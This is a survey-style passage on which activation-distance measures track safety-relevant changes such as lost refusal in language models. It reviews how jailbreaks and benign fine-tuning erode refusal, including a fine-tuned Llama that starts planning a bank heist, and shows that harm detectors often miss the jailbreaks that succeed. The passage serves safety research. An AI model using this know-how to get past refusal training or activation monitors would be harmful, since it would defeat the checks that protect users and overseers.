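# Which Activation-Distance Measures Track Safety-Relevant Behavior Change in Language Models

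## Activations, refusal and the meaning of tracking

Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but this training is fragile. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that disguises a harmful request or wraps it in a role-play or a string of odd characters, can get a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to new data, can do the same, even when nothing in the data is harmful. In both cases, the model's activations change along with its answers. An activation is the vector, or list of numbers, that a model computes for a piece of text at one stage of processing. Researchers record activations before and after the change and reduce the difference to a single number, such as a straight-line distance, an angle, or the movement along a chosen direction.

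Activation distances take little compute because they need only one pass over the prompt, while measuring a model's behavior takes hundreds of generated answers and a judge to read them. But activations also shift for reasons unrelated to safety, so a large distance alone is weak evidence that safety-relevant behavior has changed. Finding out whether a given measure rises and falls with harmful answers requires experiments.

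### One request, from input to first answer token

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, ask three versions of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for instructions on how to rob a bank. The original model answers "I can't fulfill that request." A version briefly fine-tuned on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions, begins its answer with "1. Plan the heist". A version given the same amount of training on math word problems still refuses.

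The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software first places the request inside a chat template, fixed formatting that marks whose turn it is. In Llama-3 models, five template tokens follow the request: one that closes the user's turn, three that mark the start of the assistant's turn, and a line break. Two positions matter for nearly everything researchers measure: the request's last token, where the model has read the whole request and nothing after it, and the template's last token (here the line break), which is the last thing the model reads before it answers.

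Each token starts out as a vector looked up in a table. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in a Llama model of this size, and every layer adds something to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the process for the token at position $i$ and layer $l$ as

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

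The attention step (Attn) brings in information from the current token and those before it. The MLP step, a small network, works on one token at a time. The running sum $x$ is the residual stream, and most of the measurements discussed here come from it. Because attention doesn't use later tokens, the activation at the request's last token cannot depend on the template tokens that follow. The activation at the template's last token can depend on the whole request and template.

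After the final layer, the model turns the vector at the template's last token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and uses these probabilities to select the first token of the answer. Llama-3's refusals usually open with "I", as in "I cannot". Arditi and colleagues therefore estimate the chance of a refusal without generating an answer, by adding up the probabilities of the tokens that typically begin a refusal.

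The chat template can affect whether a model refuses. In their conference slides, Zhao, Huang and colleagues report that a model may stop refusing a prompt once they delete the template tag that closes the user's turn. Their paper, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), finds that at the request's last token, activations for harmful requests that the model accepts lie close to those for harmful requests that it refuses, but at the template's last token they lie closer to those for harmless requests that it accepts. A distance therefore means little unless its author names the layer and the token. In models that write out their reasoning before answering, activations can also be measured over the reasoning text, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) averages them over that text as well as over the template tokens.

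### The difference of means

The commonest way to find a direction worth measuring is to subtract one average from another. Run a set of harmful requests through the model, average their activations at a fixed layer and token, do the same for harmless requests, and take the difference:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{harmful}} x \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{harmless}} x .$$

If each activation had only two numbers, and the group averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the difference $r$ would be (2, 0), so the averages would differ only in the first number. The length of $r$ is the distance between the two averages, and its direction is from the second average to the first.

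Arditi and colleagues compared activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They call the difference between the two mean activations at a template token the refusal direction. For Llama-3 8B, five template tokens and 32 layers give 160 candidate directions. The team chose among them by measuring, on separate validation requests, how strongly each one affected refusal when they removed it from the model or added it. The chosen direction came from the template's last token in 9 of 13 models. In both Llama-3 models, it came from the marker that closes the user's turn. Zhao and colleagues take the same difference at the request's last token and call it the harmfulness direction.

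The name "refusal direction" is slightly too specific for what is computed, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. An aligned model, one with its safety training intact, refuses nearly all the harmful requests and accepts nearly all the harmless ones, so the difference reflects both what the requests ask for and what the model is about to do. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), whose method *RAS* scores models by their refusal directions, keep the name but do not assume that the direction isolates refusal from the recognition of harm.

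### Labeling the answers

Any claim about behavior depends on how the answers were labeled. Cao and colleagues used two language models as judges to sort each answer into one of four classes. An answer is a refusal if it declines outright, and a deflection if it neither declines nor helps, for example by lecturing or answering a safer question. It is compliance if it provides substantive content toward the request, even if that content is partial or comes with disclaimers. The fourth class is incoherent text. Harmful compliance is compliance with a harmful request.

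A simpler method is to search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", but these don't reliably show whether an answer is harmful. After Arditi and colleagues disabled refusal in one model, it answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a harmless mixture of baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, and used no refusal phrase. Another answer opened with a refusal but then gave the harmful help. The team therefore paired the phrase search with a classifier for harmful content.

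Studies also differ in where they separate deflection from compliance. Cao and colleagues count partial help with caveats as compliance. The judge in *RAS* must give a zero to content that is relevant but cannot directly resolve the request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-level scale and counts responses as harmful from the third level, partial compliance, upward. It also counts instructions that would fail in practice as harmful.

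Schwinn and colleagues collected 6,642 human labels for answers to harmful requests, most of them produced under jailbreak attacks, and compared four automated judges with those labels. On a balanced sample, the judges did little better than chance. However, people labeled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most plain refusals, the easy cases. Judging is probably easier without jailbreaks. Cao and colleagues' two judges agreed on 98.7 percent of answers after LoRA fine-tuning (which trains a small set of added weights) and on 93.3 percent after full fine-tuning. But agreement between judges does not guarantee accuracy, since Schwinn and colleagues found kinds of request on which their judges were nearly unanimous and consistently disagreed with the human labels. How a judge model is asked also matters. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking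 Evaluators* (2026) reports that evaluation methods using the same judge model differ substantially in their agreement with human labels.

The usual summary of the labels is the attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because the rate is the share of *goals* met, not the share of attacks that work. If an attacker may try $K$ times and one success is enough, a request with success probability $p$ per try counts as a success with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. When $p$ is one percent, 392 tries raise that probability to 98 percent, so two ASRs are comparable only if they are based on the same number of tries. Without a jailbreak, they got an ASR of 0.83 from Llama 2 7B Chat by drawing 50 samples per request at a high randomness setting. An earlier study had reported 0.31 for the same model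 and requests, using one sample per request.

Judge errors shift the rate as well. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give the case of two models with a true rate of 0.5 each and a judge that is 80 percent accurate on both. The measured rates can still be 0.60 and 0.46, because the judge errs toward "harmful" on one model and toward "safe" on the other. An activation measure that failed to separate these two models would be right, and a comparison with ASR would mark it down.

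### What it means to track behavior

A measure tracks behavior if it ranks requests, prompts or whole models by how far their behavior changed, on data not used to choose the measure. Both of the fine-tuned Llamas in the bank example differ from the original, so almost any distance will be above zero for both. A measure that tracks refusal must be larger for the model that now plans the heist. It need not give the rate of compliance, and Cao and colleagues say their own readout ranks the fine-tuned versions of one model without being a compliance rate. Tracking also does not show that the shift in activations *causes* the behavior.

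Three statistics do most of the scoring:

- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. If two requests that got harmful help score 0.9 and 0.4, and two refused ones score 0.5 and 0.1, three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5.
- Pearson correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line, from −1 to 1. For four models whose activations moved by 1, 2, 3 and 4 units and whose compliance is 2, 4, 6 and 60 percent, it is 0.81.
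- Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks. For those four models it is 1, because the order is perfect.

A high value on any of them can belong to quite different questions, and four in particular get mixed up.

| Question | Cases to put in order | Label to check against |
|---|---|---|
| Is the request harmful? | Harmful and harmless requests | What the request asks for |
| Is the prompt an attempted jailbreak? | Jailbreak and ordinary prompts | How its author built the prompt |
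| Will the jailbreak succeed? | Jailbreak prompts to one model | That model's answer, as labeled by a judge |
| Which model has lost more refusal? | Models given the same requests | Each model's harmful compliance or ASR |

The labels for the first two are set before any model answers, so success on them cannot show that a measure tracks behavior. For example, *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that jailbreak and benign prompts become separable in early layers, but that comparison groups failed jailbreaks with successful ones.

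In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) show that a score can detect harmful prompts but fail to identify the jailbreaks that succeed. They trained a score on the attention patterns of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to tell harmful prompts from benign ones, then tested it on 100 harmful and 100 benign goals, each in a plain and a jailbreak-wrapped version. The score separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.936 on plain versions and 0.803 on wrapped ones. Wrapping raised the share of harmful answers from 5 to 27 percent. Among the 100 wrapped harmful prompts, the AUROC for telling the 27 successes from the 73 failures was 0.220, so the successful jailbreaks mostly scored as less harmful than the failed ones. A filter built on the score, set to block about 5 percent of benign prompts, blocked 42.5 percent of the failed attacks and 14.8 percent of the successful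 ones.

Inverting the score would not make it a reliable predictor of success across models. On a Mistral model, which already complied with most of the plain requests, the corresponding figure was 0.491, no better than guessing. In Llama, at least, the internal features did contain predictive information, since a classifier that Luo and colleagues trained on outcomes using the same features reached 0.930 on wrapped prompts it had not seen.

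Classifiers trained on outcomes can fail on attack methods missing from their training data. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts by 35 methods and trained classifiers on the activation of the prompt's final token to predict which would succeed. When the training data included every method, accuracy passed 80 percent in three of five models. When they held one method out and tested on it, accuracy often fell below chance, except in the Mistral model. This is why the definition of tracking requires new data, and why that data should include new kinds of cases, such as another attack or another model, as well as new examples.

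The fourth question compares models rather than individual prompts. Huang and colleagues scored 18 model variants that they had not used to calibrate the method. The scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.851 with 100 × (1 − ASR), where ASR is the attack success rate. Scores averaged over a fixed set of prompts can rank models well even if they don't predict which of those prompts a given model will answer.

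### Ways to find a correlation that is not there

Computing a measure at every layer and token and reporting only the best result can make a meaningless measure look good. Six models can be ranked in 720 orders, so a meaningless measure has a 1 in 720 chance of ranking them perfectly. Over 160 independent tries, one for each layer and template token of Llama-3 8B, the chance of at least one perfect ranking is about 20 percent. Neighboring layers resemble each other, which lowers that figure but doesn't remove the problem. The remedy is to choose the layers and tokens before the final evaluation. Arditi and colleagues chose theirs on validation requests, Huang and colleagues set their range of layers before scoring the held-out models, and Cao and colleagues summarize each model by the median over a set range of deep layers.

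Averaging before correlating is harder to spot. Suppose a researcher sorts requests into ten equal bins by how far their activations moved, and compliance rises evenly from 45.5 percent in the lowest bin to 54.5 percent in the highest. Bin number then has a correlation of 1 with average compliance and about 0.06 with whether the model complied with each request. Both figures are correct, but only the second describes how well the measure orders individual requests.

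Another limitation is the small number of models. For the six Gemma variants in *RAS*, the Pearson correlation is 0.994 and the Spearman correlation is 0.771, with a 95 percent interval of 0.00 to 1.00 for the Spearman correlation. Even that interval may be too narrow, because the resampling treats the variants as unrelated when they all derive from one model. Luo and colleagues measured the effect of a similar overlap in their own data, where 23 combinations of model, attack and judge all drew on one pool of 200 goals. They estimate that the 23 results carry about as much information as 2.5 independent ones.

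## The distance measures and the changes each one ignores

A distance measure turns thousands of differences between two activations into one number, so it has to leave something out. Researchers usually describe what a measure leaves out by naming the transformations that don't change its value. Four matter here:

- Scaling multiplies every activation by the same positive number.
- Shifting adds the same vector to every activation.
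- Rotation turns the whole set of activations around the origin and keeps every length and angle. By convention it includes mirror reflections.
- An invertible linear map can also stretch some directions more than others, or skew them, provided that another map can undo the result.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such measures by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), explains that scaling and rotation are special cases of invertible linear maps. A measure that is unchanged by every invertible linear map is therefore also unchanged by scaling and rotation. This can be a drawback, because the change in behavior may come from the movement that the measure ignores.

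### Three changes to one activation

Imagine a model whose activations have only three numbers. The first is large for every prompt. The second separates harmful from harmless requests, and the third varies a lot for reasons unrelated to safety. Harmless requests average (100, 0, 0) and harmful ones (100, 6, 0), so the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, is (0, 1, 0). One harmful request sits exactly at the harmful mean, $x = (100, 6, 0)$, and the model refuses it. Now consider three changes to its activation:

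- Change A moves it to (100, 0, 0), and the model stops refusing.
- Change B moves it to (100, 6, 20), and the model still refuses.
- Change C multiplies it by 1.2, giving (120, 7.2, 0), and the model still refuses.

The numbers are invented, and we assume that only A changes whether the model refuses. A useful measure should give A a clearly different value from the other two.

Two measures need nothing except the old activation $x$ and the new one $x'$. The L2 (Euclidean) distance is the straight-line length of the shift, and the cosine similarity compares directions:

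$$\|x'-x\| = \sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i-x_i)^2}, \qquad \cos(x,x') = \frac{x\cdot x'}{\|x\|\,\|x'\|}.$$

Here $x\cdot x'$ is the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

Three other measures need some reference data. Centered cosine subtracts a center $c$, usually the mean of a set of activations, before comparing directions. The projection is the inner product with a direction $\hat r$ of length 1. The Mahalanobis distance uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how widely the reference activations vary in each direction:

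$$\cos(x-c,\;x'-c), \qquad \hat r\cdot x, \qquad \sqrt{(x'-x)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x'-x)}.$$

If the coordinates vary independently, the Mahalanobis formula divides each part of the shift by the standard deviation along that axis, then takes the ordinary length. Suppose that the variances are 25, 1 and 100, so that the standard deviations are 5, 1 and 10, and let the center be (100, 3, 0), halfway between the two means. The readings are then:

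| Measure | A (refusal flips) | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 6 | 20 | 20.04 |
| Raw cosine | 0.998 | 0.981 | 1 |
| Centered cosine | −1 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Projection, starting from 6 | 0 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 6 | 2 | 4.2 |

A is the smallest change by L2 distance, less than a third the size of the two harmless ones, because L2 weights movement in all directions equally. Raw cosine does no better because all the activations share the large first coordinate. Crossing the whole gap between harmful and harmless therefore turns the activation by only 3.4 degrees, while B turns it by 11.3 degrees.

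Subtracting the center removes the shared coordinate and makes A an exact reversal. But the centered cosines for B and C are also far below 1, so flagging every value under 0.5 would flag all three. C no longer counts as zero change because stretching an activation away from the origin can change its direction from the center. The results also depend on which center is used. If it is the harmless mean, A lands exactly on it and its cosine is undefined.

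The projection gives the clearest result, but only because refusal depends on it in this example. Movement at right angles to the chosen direction, however large, doesn't change the projection, so an error in the direction can make the measurement badly wrong. If the estimated refusal direction were tilted ten degrees toward the third axis, change B would raise the projection by about 3.5 even though the model refuses as before.

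Mahalanobis distance also puts A first, because a shift of 6 is extreme on an axis where requests normally vary by 1. But a direction in which the reference data barely vary can dominate the distance without affecting behavior. If the variance of the third coordinate were 0.01 instead of 100, its standard deviation would be 0.1, and a shift of 1 along that axis would score 10, compared with 6 for the change that flips refusal.

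Such directions are common. A covariance matrix estimated from 256 prompts has no inverse when activations have 4,096 entries, because the prompts' activations don't vary at all in most directions. Analysts can add a small constant to every variance or keep only the directions with the most variance, and either choice affects the distances.

### Separation, and a shift that it misses

Researchers often use a projection to ask how well a model separates two classes of requests. The usual score is $d'$, the gap between the two mean projections divided by their pooled standard deviation:

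$$d' = \frac{m_1-m_0}{\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_0^2)/2}}.$$

With means of 6 and 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in each class, $d'$ is 6. Doubling all the projections or adding the same constant to all of them leaves $d'$ at 6.

That second property can hide a loss of refusal. Suppose fine-tuning lowers every request's projection onto the refusal direction by 6. Harmful requests now sit where harmless ones used to be, and if the later layers work as before, the model answers them. But $d'$ is still 6, because the harmless requests moved down by the same amount. The mean projection of the harmful requests onto the original direction would show the drop.

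### Whether to count length

L2 distance and cosine differ most on change C, which alters only the length of the activation. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent (2026)* argues for ignoring length because direction carries meaning, while length along a direction carries intensity. It adds the practical reason that residual-stream activations get longer with depth in standard transformers, so L2 distances from early and late layers are not on the same scale.

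Length can be informative, though. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) describes a score that uses how far activations move between tokens and between layers to predict whether a model's answer is correct. On the Qwen3 family of reasoning models, replacing L2 distance with cosine made the score much worse, and the cosine version that compared successive tokens often fell below chance. On two models without that kind of reasoning training, the cosine versions were sometimes as good or better. The experiment concerned correctness, not safety, but it is a reason to test both measures before discarding length.

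### Anisotropy and dominant dimensions

The constant 100 in the example imitates anisotropy, the tendency of activations in real models to point the same way. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) computed the average cosine between the activations of randomly chosen words in three early language models. If activations pointed evenly in all directions, the average would be about 0. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 through 8 and almost 1 in the last layer.

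A cosine is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline. If random words have an average cosine of 0.99, a cosine of 0.95 between two uses of the same word means the two uses are less alike than random words. Ethayarajh computed the baseline separately for each layer and subtracted it.

Two years later, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced most of the effect to a few dimensions, meaning single entries of the activation vector. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension,

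$$\cos(x,y) = \sum_i \frac{x_i\,y_i}{\|x\|\,\|y\|},$$

so they could calculate how much each dimension contributed. In two late layers of the model XLNet, one dimension out of 768 supplied about 99 percent of the average cosine. In the final layer, the largest dimension averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

A large constant pushes every cosine toward 1 but may not change which pairs are most alike. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by removing the top dimensions and recomputing the cosines for the same pairs. In XLNet's final layer, the new cosines explained only 2.8 percent of the variance in the old ones after one dimension was removed. In GPT-2's final layer, they explained 82 percent after one dimension was removed and 23 percent after three. The dominant dimensions therefore controlled the differences between pairs as well as the average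 cosine. L2 distance led to similar conclusions.

These dimensions dominated cosine but had much less influence on what the models predicted. Setting a single one of them to zero in GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the predicted words, although the mismatch was milder in BERT. Their values depended strongly on whether a token was a period or came first in the text. Cosine between activations at different kinds of token may therefore measure little beyond that difference in token type.

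Subtracting the mean helped in most of the models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions also had very high variance. Standardization, which also divides each dimension by its standard deviation, worked best. It made cosines agree better with human ratings of word similarity in nearly all layers. L2 distance after standardization is Mahalanobis distance without the correlations between dimensions, so it has the same weakness with dimensions that hardly vary.

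Experiments on newer models suggest that the large dimensions are not just noise. In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) set one dimension at a time to zero in every layer and tested the models on exam questions in 57 subjects. For each subject, they picked the dimension whose removal did the most damage. Removing it lowered average accuracy from 73 to 22 percent in Qwen-3-8B and from 57 to 42 percent in Gemma-2-2B. Picking the worst of thousands of dimensions exaggerates small drops, but it is unlikely to account for much of a 51-point drop. The 100 dimensions with the largest average size included 89 percent of the ten whose removal did the most damage.

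The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Timkey and van Schijndel changed one layer at a time and looked at word predictions. Together, they suggest that standardization may suppress dimensions that the model needs. But a dimension that is essential for answering biology questions can be irrelevant to refusal.

The severity of anisotropy also depends on which vector the researcher records. *Lost in State Space* (2026) studied Mamba, an architecture that compresses the text so far into a running state instead of using attention. For ten sentences on unrelated topics, the final states had an average cosine of 0.9999, compared with 0.453 when the researchers averaged the same model's outputs over all tokens. In the transformer Qwen3-4B, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found a token with extremely large activations whose direction and length stayed almost the same across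 inputs and later layers. A distance measured at that token would be close to zero whatever the prompt asked for.

Anisotropy also affects significance tests. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that what a layer of Llama adds to the residual stream is concentrated in about 500 to 800 of 4,096 dimensions. Cosines between vectors pointing in random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a standard deviation of about 0.016, so a cosine of −0.1 would be more than six standard deviations from zero. The paper instead measured cosines between the contributions of neighboring layers at unrelated tokens and found a standard deviation of 0.033, which puts −0.1 about three standard deviations from zero. A baseline from unrelated prompts would likewise guard against overstating the evidence that a jailbreak moved an activation toward some direction.

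### Why the ordinary inner product may be the wrong one

L2 distance, cosine and projection all use the ordinary inner product, which gives each coordinate equal weight. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) argue that training gives no reason to prefer this inner product over others.

In their setup, a model turns a text $x$ into a final vector $\lambda(x)$, and each word $y$ has an output vector $\gamma(y)$. The probability of $y$ as the next word is proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y))$. Now take any invertible matrix $A$, replace every $\gamma(y)$ with $A\gamma(y)$, and replace every $\lambda(x)$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda(x)$. The two changes cancel:

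$$\big(A^{-\top}\lambda(x)\big)^\top A\,\gamma(y) = \lambda(x)^\top A^{-1}A\,\gamma(y) = \lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y).$$

Every probability is the same as before. The training objective depends only on those probabilities, so its value is the same for both versions. But the angles between output vectors change. For example, two concepts with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. If $A$ multiplies the second coordinate by 10, the directions become (1, 10) and (1, −10), and their cosine is −0.98. The same two concepts can therefore appear unrelated in one version of a model and nearly opposite in another, even though both versions produce identical probabilities.

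Park and colleagues propose choosing an inner product under which concepts that can vary independently, such as English versus French and male versus female, are at right angles. With some further assumptions, this leads to

$$\langle \gamma, \gamma'\rangle_C = \gamma^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\gamma',$$

where the covariance is taken over all the words in the vocabulary. Like Mahalanobis distance, it divides out the spread of the data. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, most pairs among 27 concepts were nearly at right angles under this inner product, and the exceptions were mostly related concepts, such as pairs of languages.

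That result is weaker evidence than it looks. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) respond in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the same orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway, and dividing out the covariance strengthens the effect. The method also relies on pairs of single words that differ only in the concept. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pairs, and harmfulness probably has none either. Park and colleagues also leave out the intermediate layers, where researchers usually look for refusal.

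The objection to the ordinary inner product still holds despite these problems with the replacement. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that how far it applies depends partly on where in the model the vectors come from. Attention compares vectors called queries and keys through their inner products, so stretching all the queries along one direction and shrinking the keys to match leaves the output unchanged. Angles between two keys are therefore arbitrary. The same adjustment has no effect on the residual stream, which makes it a safer place to measure angles.

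Yao and colleagues also distinguish a difference of means from a linear probe, though researchers store both in the same form. A difference of means is a movement through activation space, while a linear probe is a classifier whose weights score activations by a weighted sum. If a coordinate becomes ten times larger, its entry in the difference of means grows tenfold, but the probe's weight for it must shrink tenfold to give the same score. The cosine between a probe and a refusal direction therefore depends on the units of each coordinate, as does the projection of a shift onto either one.

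### Comparing whole sets of activations

Subtracting one activation from another makes sense only if their entries correspond. The entries don't correspond when two models were trained separately from different random starting points. The 17th entry in one model then has no particular relation to the 17th in the other, and the vectors may have different numbers of entries. In such cases, researchers run the same prompts through both models and collect the activations in two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per prompt. They then compare the geometric arrangement of the rows in $X$ with that in $Y$.

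Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment) first subtracts each column's mean. The product $XX^\top$ then lists the inner products between all pairs of prompts in the first model, and $YY^\top$ does so for the second. CKA is the cosine between these two lists:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\;YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|\,\|YY^\top\|}.$$

It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the prompts have the same pattern of similarities in both models. Orthogonal Procrustes instead rotates one table to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the distance that remains:

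$$\min_{Q\ \text{orthogonal}} \|XQ-Y\|.$$

Mutual nearest neighbors is simpler. For each of $N$ prompts $i$, find the $k$ closest other prompts in each model, $\mathcal N_X(i)$ and $\mathcal N_Y(i)$, and average the share that the two lists have in common:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{|\mathcal N_X(i)\cap\mathcal N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

If a prompt has ten neighbors in each model and six are the same, the prompt scores 0.6. The variant that Klabunde and colleagues describe divides the six by the number of distinct neighbors, 14, and gives 0.43.

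The table below shows which transformations leave each measure unchanged. In the first six rows, the transformation acts on all the activations, and the researcher then recomputes the center, direction and covariance. In the last three rows, it acts on only one of the two models.

| Measure | Scaling | Shifting | Rotation | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | Changes | Same | Same | Changes |
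| Raw cosine | Same | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Centered cosine | Same | Same | Same | Changes |
| Projection of a shift on the refusal direction | Changes | Same | Same | Changes |
| Separation $d'$ along the refusal direction | Same | Same | Same | Changes |
| Mahalanobis distance | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Linear CKA | Same | Same | Same | Changes |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | Changes | Changes | Same | Changes |
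| Mutual nearest neighbors (by cosine) | Same | Changes | Same | Changes |

Preprocessing and the choice of distance can affect which changes a measure ignores. Procrustes ignores shifts if both activation tables are centered first. It also ignores scaling if the centered tables are rescaled to the same overall size. Nearest-neighbor measures ignore shifts if they use L2 distance to find neighbors.

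None of the three measures for whole models ignores every invertible linear map. Some researchers have argued that a measure should, since the next layer could undo any such map. The main objection, which Klabunde and colleagues recount, is that when there are fewer prompts than dimensions, an invertible linear map can turn almost any set of activations into any other. With 256 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, a measure that ignored all these maps would therefore score almost any two models as identical.

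### When ignoring rotation hides the change

A measure used to compare separately trained models must ignore rotation. The order of the entries in an activation vector is arbitrary, and two models may represent the same distinctions along different axes. A measure sensitive to rotation would show large differences between models that process prompts in the same way.

A fine-tuned model is a different case because it starts as a copy of its parent. Its axes initially mean the same thing, and its later layers begin with weights that use the parent's refusal direction. Suppose that fine-tuning swapped the two groups in the three-number model, so that harmful requests averaged (100, 0, 0) and harmless ones (100, 6, 0), with everything else mirrored to match. If the later layers didn't change, the model would answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. Because the new arrangement is a mirror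 image of the old one, CKA and mutual nearest neighbors on centered activations would both be 1, and the Procrustes distance would be 0. The projection on the parent's refusal direction would show the swap, changing from 6 to 0 for harmful requests and from 0 to 6 for harmless ones.

Klabunde and colleagues similarly warn that, when applied to model outputs, a measure that ignores column order would treat two classifiers as equivalent even if they gave 100 percent probability to different classes. They advise against ignoring rotation whenever the axes have fixed meanings.

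CKA has another weakness that doesn't depend on rotation. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, adjusted random noise to raise its similarity scores with recordings from monkeys' brains. On one set of recordings, CKA approached 1 even though a classifier could still extract less information about the monkeys' task from the adjusted noise than from the recordings.

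The reason is that CKA weights each independent direction of variation by the square of its variance. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$, replacing direction $k$ with unrelated noise of the same size lowers CKA from 1 to about

$$\frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

In the three-number model, with variances of 25, 1 and 100, scrambling the refusal coordinate would give a CKA of 10,625/10,626, or 0.9999. Angular Procrustes, a version of the Procrustes measure rescaled to run from 0 to 1, would fall to about 0.92. Cloos and colleagues found that a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA on their data, but that the Procrustes score could be much lower when CKA was high.

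Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) derive a related result in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. They give every prompt a random target value, fit a weighted sum of each model's activations to predict those values, and compare the two sets of predictions. With a suitable penalty on large weights, the normalized average agreement over many random targets is exactly CKA. Refusal is only one of the many distinctions this average covers, so it can change while the average stays high. A small Procrustes distance is a stricter condition. It guarantees that the average difference between the predictions is small, but that difference can be small even when the Procrustes distance isn't. Both results, however, assume that new weights are fitted for each model. The later layers of a fine-tuned model start with inherited weights, which may no longer suit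 activations that a newly fitted readout would handle well.

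## Jailbreak prompts and movement along the harmfulness and refusal directions

A jailbreak changes the prompt but not the model. Because the weights, axes and refusal direction stay the same, the difference between two activations is easier to interpret than it would be across two models. But the wrapper around the request also changes the prompt's length, format and often its last word, and each of these changes moves the activation. Comparing successful jailbreaks with failed ones, ideally within one type of wrapper, would help separate these side effects from the change associated with compliance. Most of the evidence instead compares successful jailbreaks with plain requests that the model refused.

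### Jailbreak vectors

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, collected 26 types of jailbreak, from role-play to suffixes of meaningless characters, and applied them to 352 harmful requests on seven chat models. For each type $j$ that often worked on a given model, they ran the jailbreak and plain versions of the same requests, subtracted the activations at what they call the last instruction token, and averaged over a training set $D$ of 282 pairs:

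$$v_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D}\big(x_{\text{jailbreak}} - x_{\text{plain}}\big).$$

A jailbreak vector is the difference between the mean activations for jailbreak requests and plain requests. The main experiments use vectors from the middle layer of each model.

In the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, every pair of jailbreak vectors had a positive cosine similarity, with averages between 0.49 and 0.66. Unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions would have cosine similarities near 0, so Ball and colleagues take this as a sign of a common mechanism.

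That baseline is probably too low. All the vectors start from the mean activation of the plain requests, and this alone makes them look alike. If the plain mean and two jailbreak means were equally far from one another, they would form an equilateral triangle, and the two vectors would meet at 60 degrees, which is a cosine of 0.5.

Ball and colleagues included a control with the same starting point, a vector built from requests translated into Italian. The translation did not work as a jailbreak, and the vector's cosines with the jailbreak vectors were markedly lower, as were those of an unrelated vector for happiness. The controls were meant to rule out anisotropy, but the Italian one also suggests that the shared starting point doesn't fully explain the similarity among jailbreak vectors. This evidence is inconclusive because a translation may move the activation less than a long wrapper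 does. If the Italian shift were half as long as the other two sides of the triangle, its expected cosine would be only 0.25.

### Using one jailbreak's vector against another

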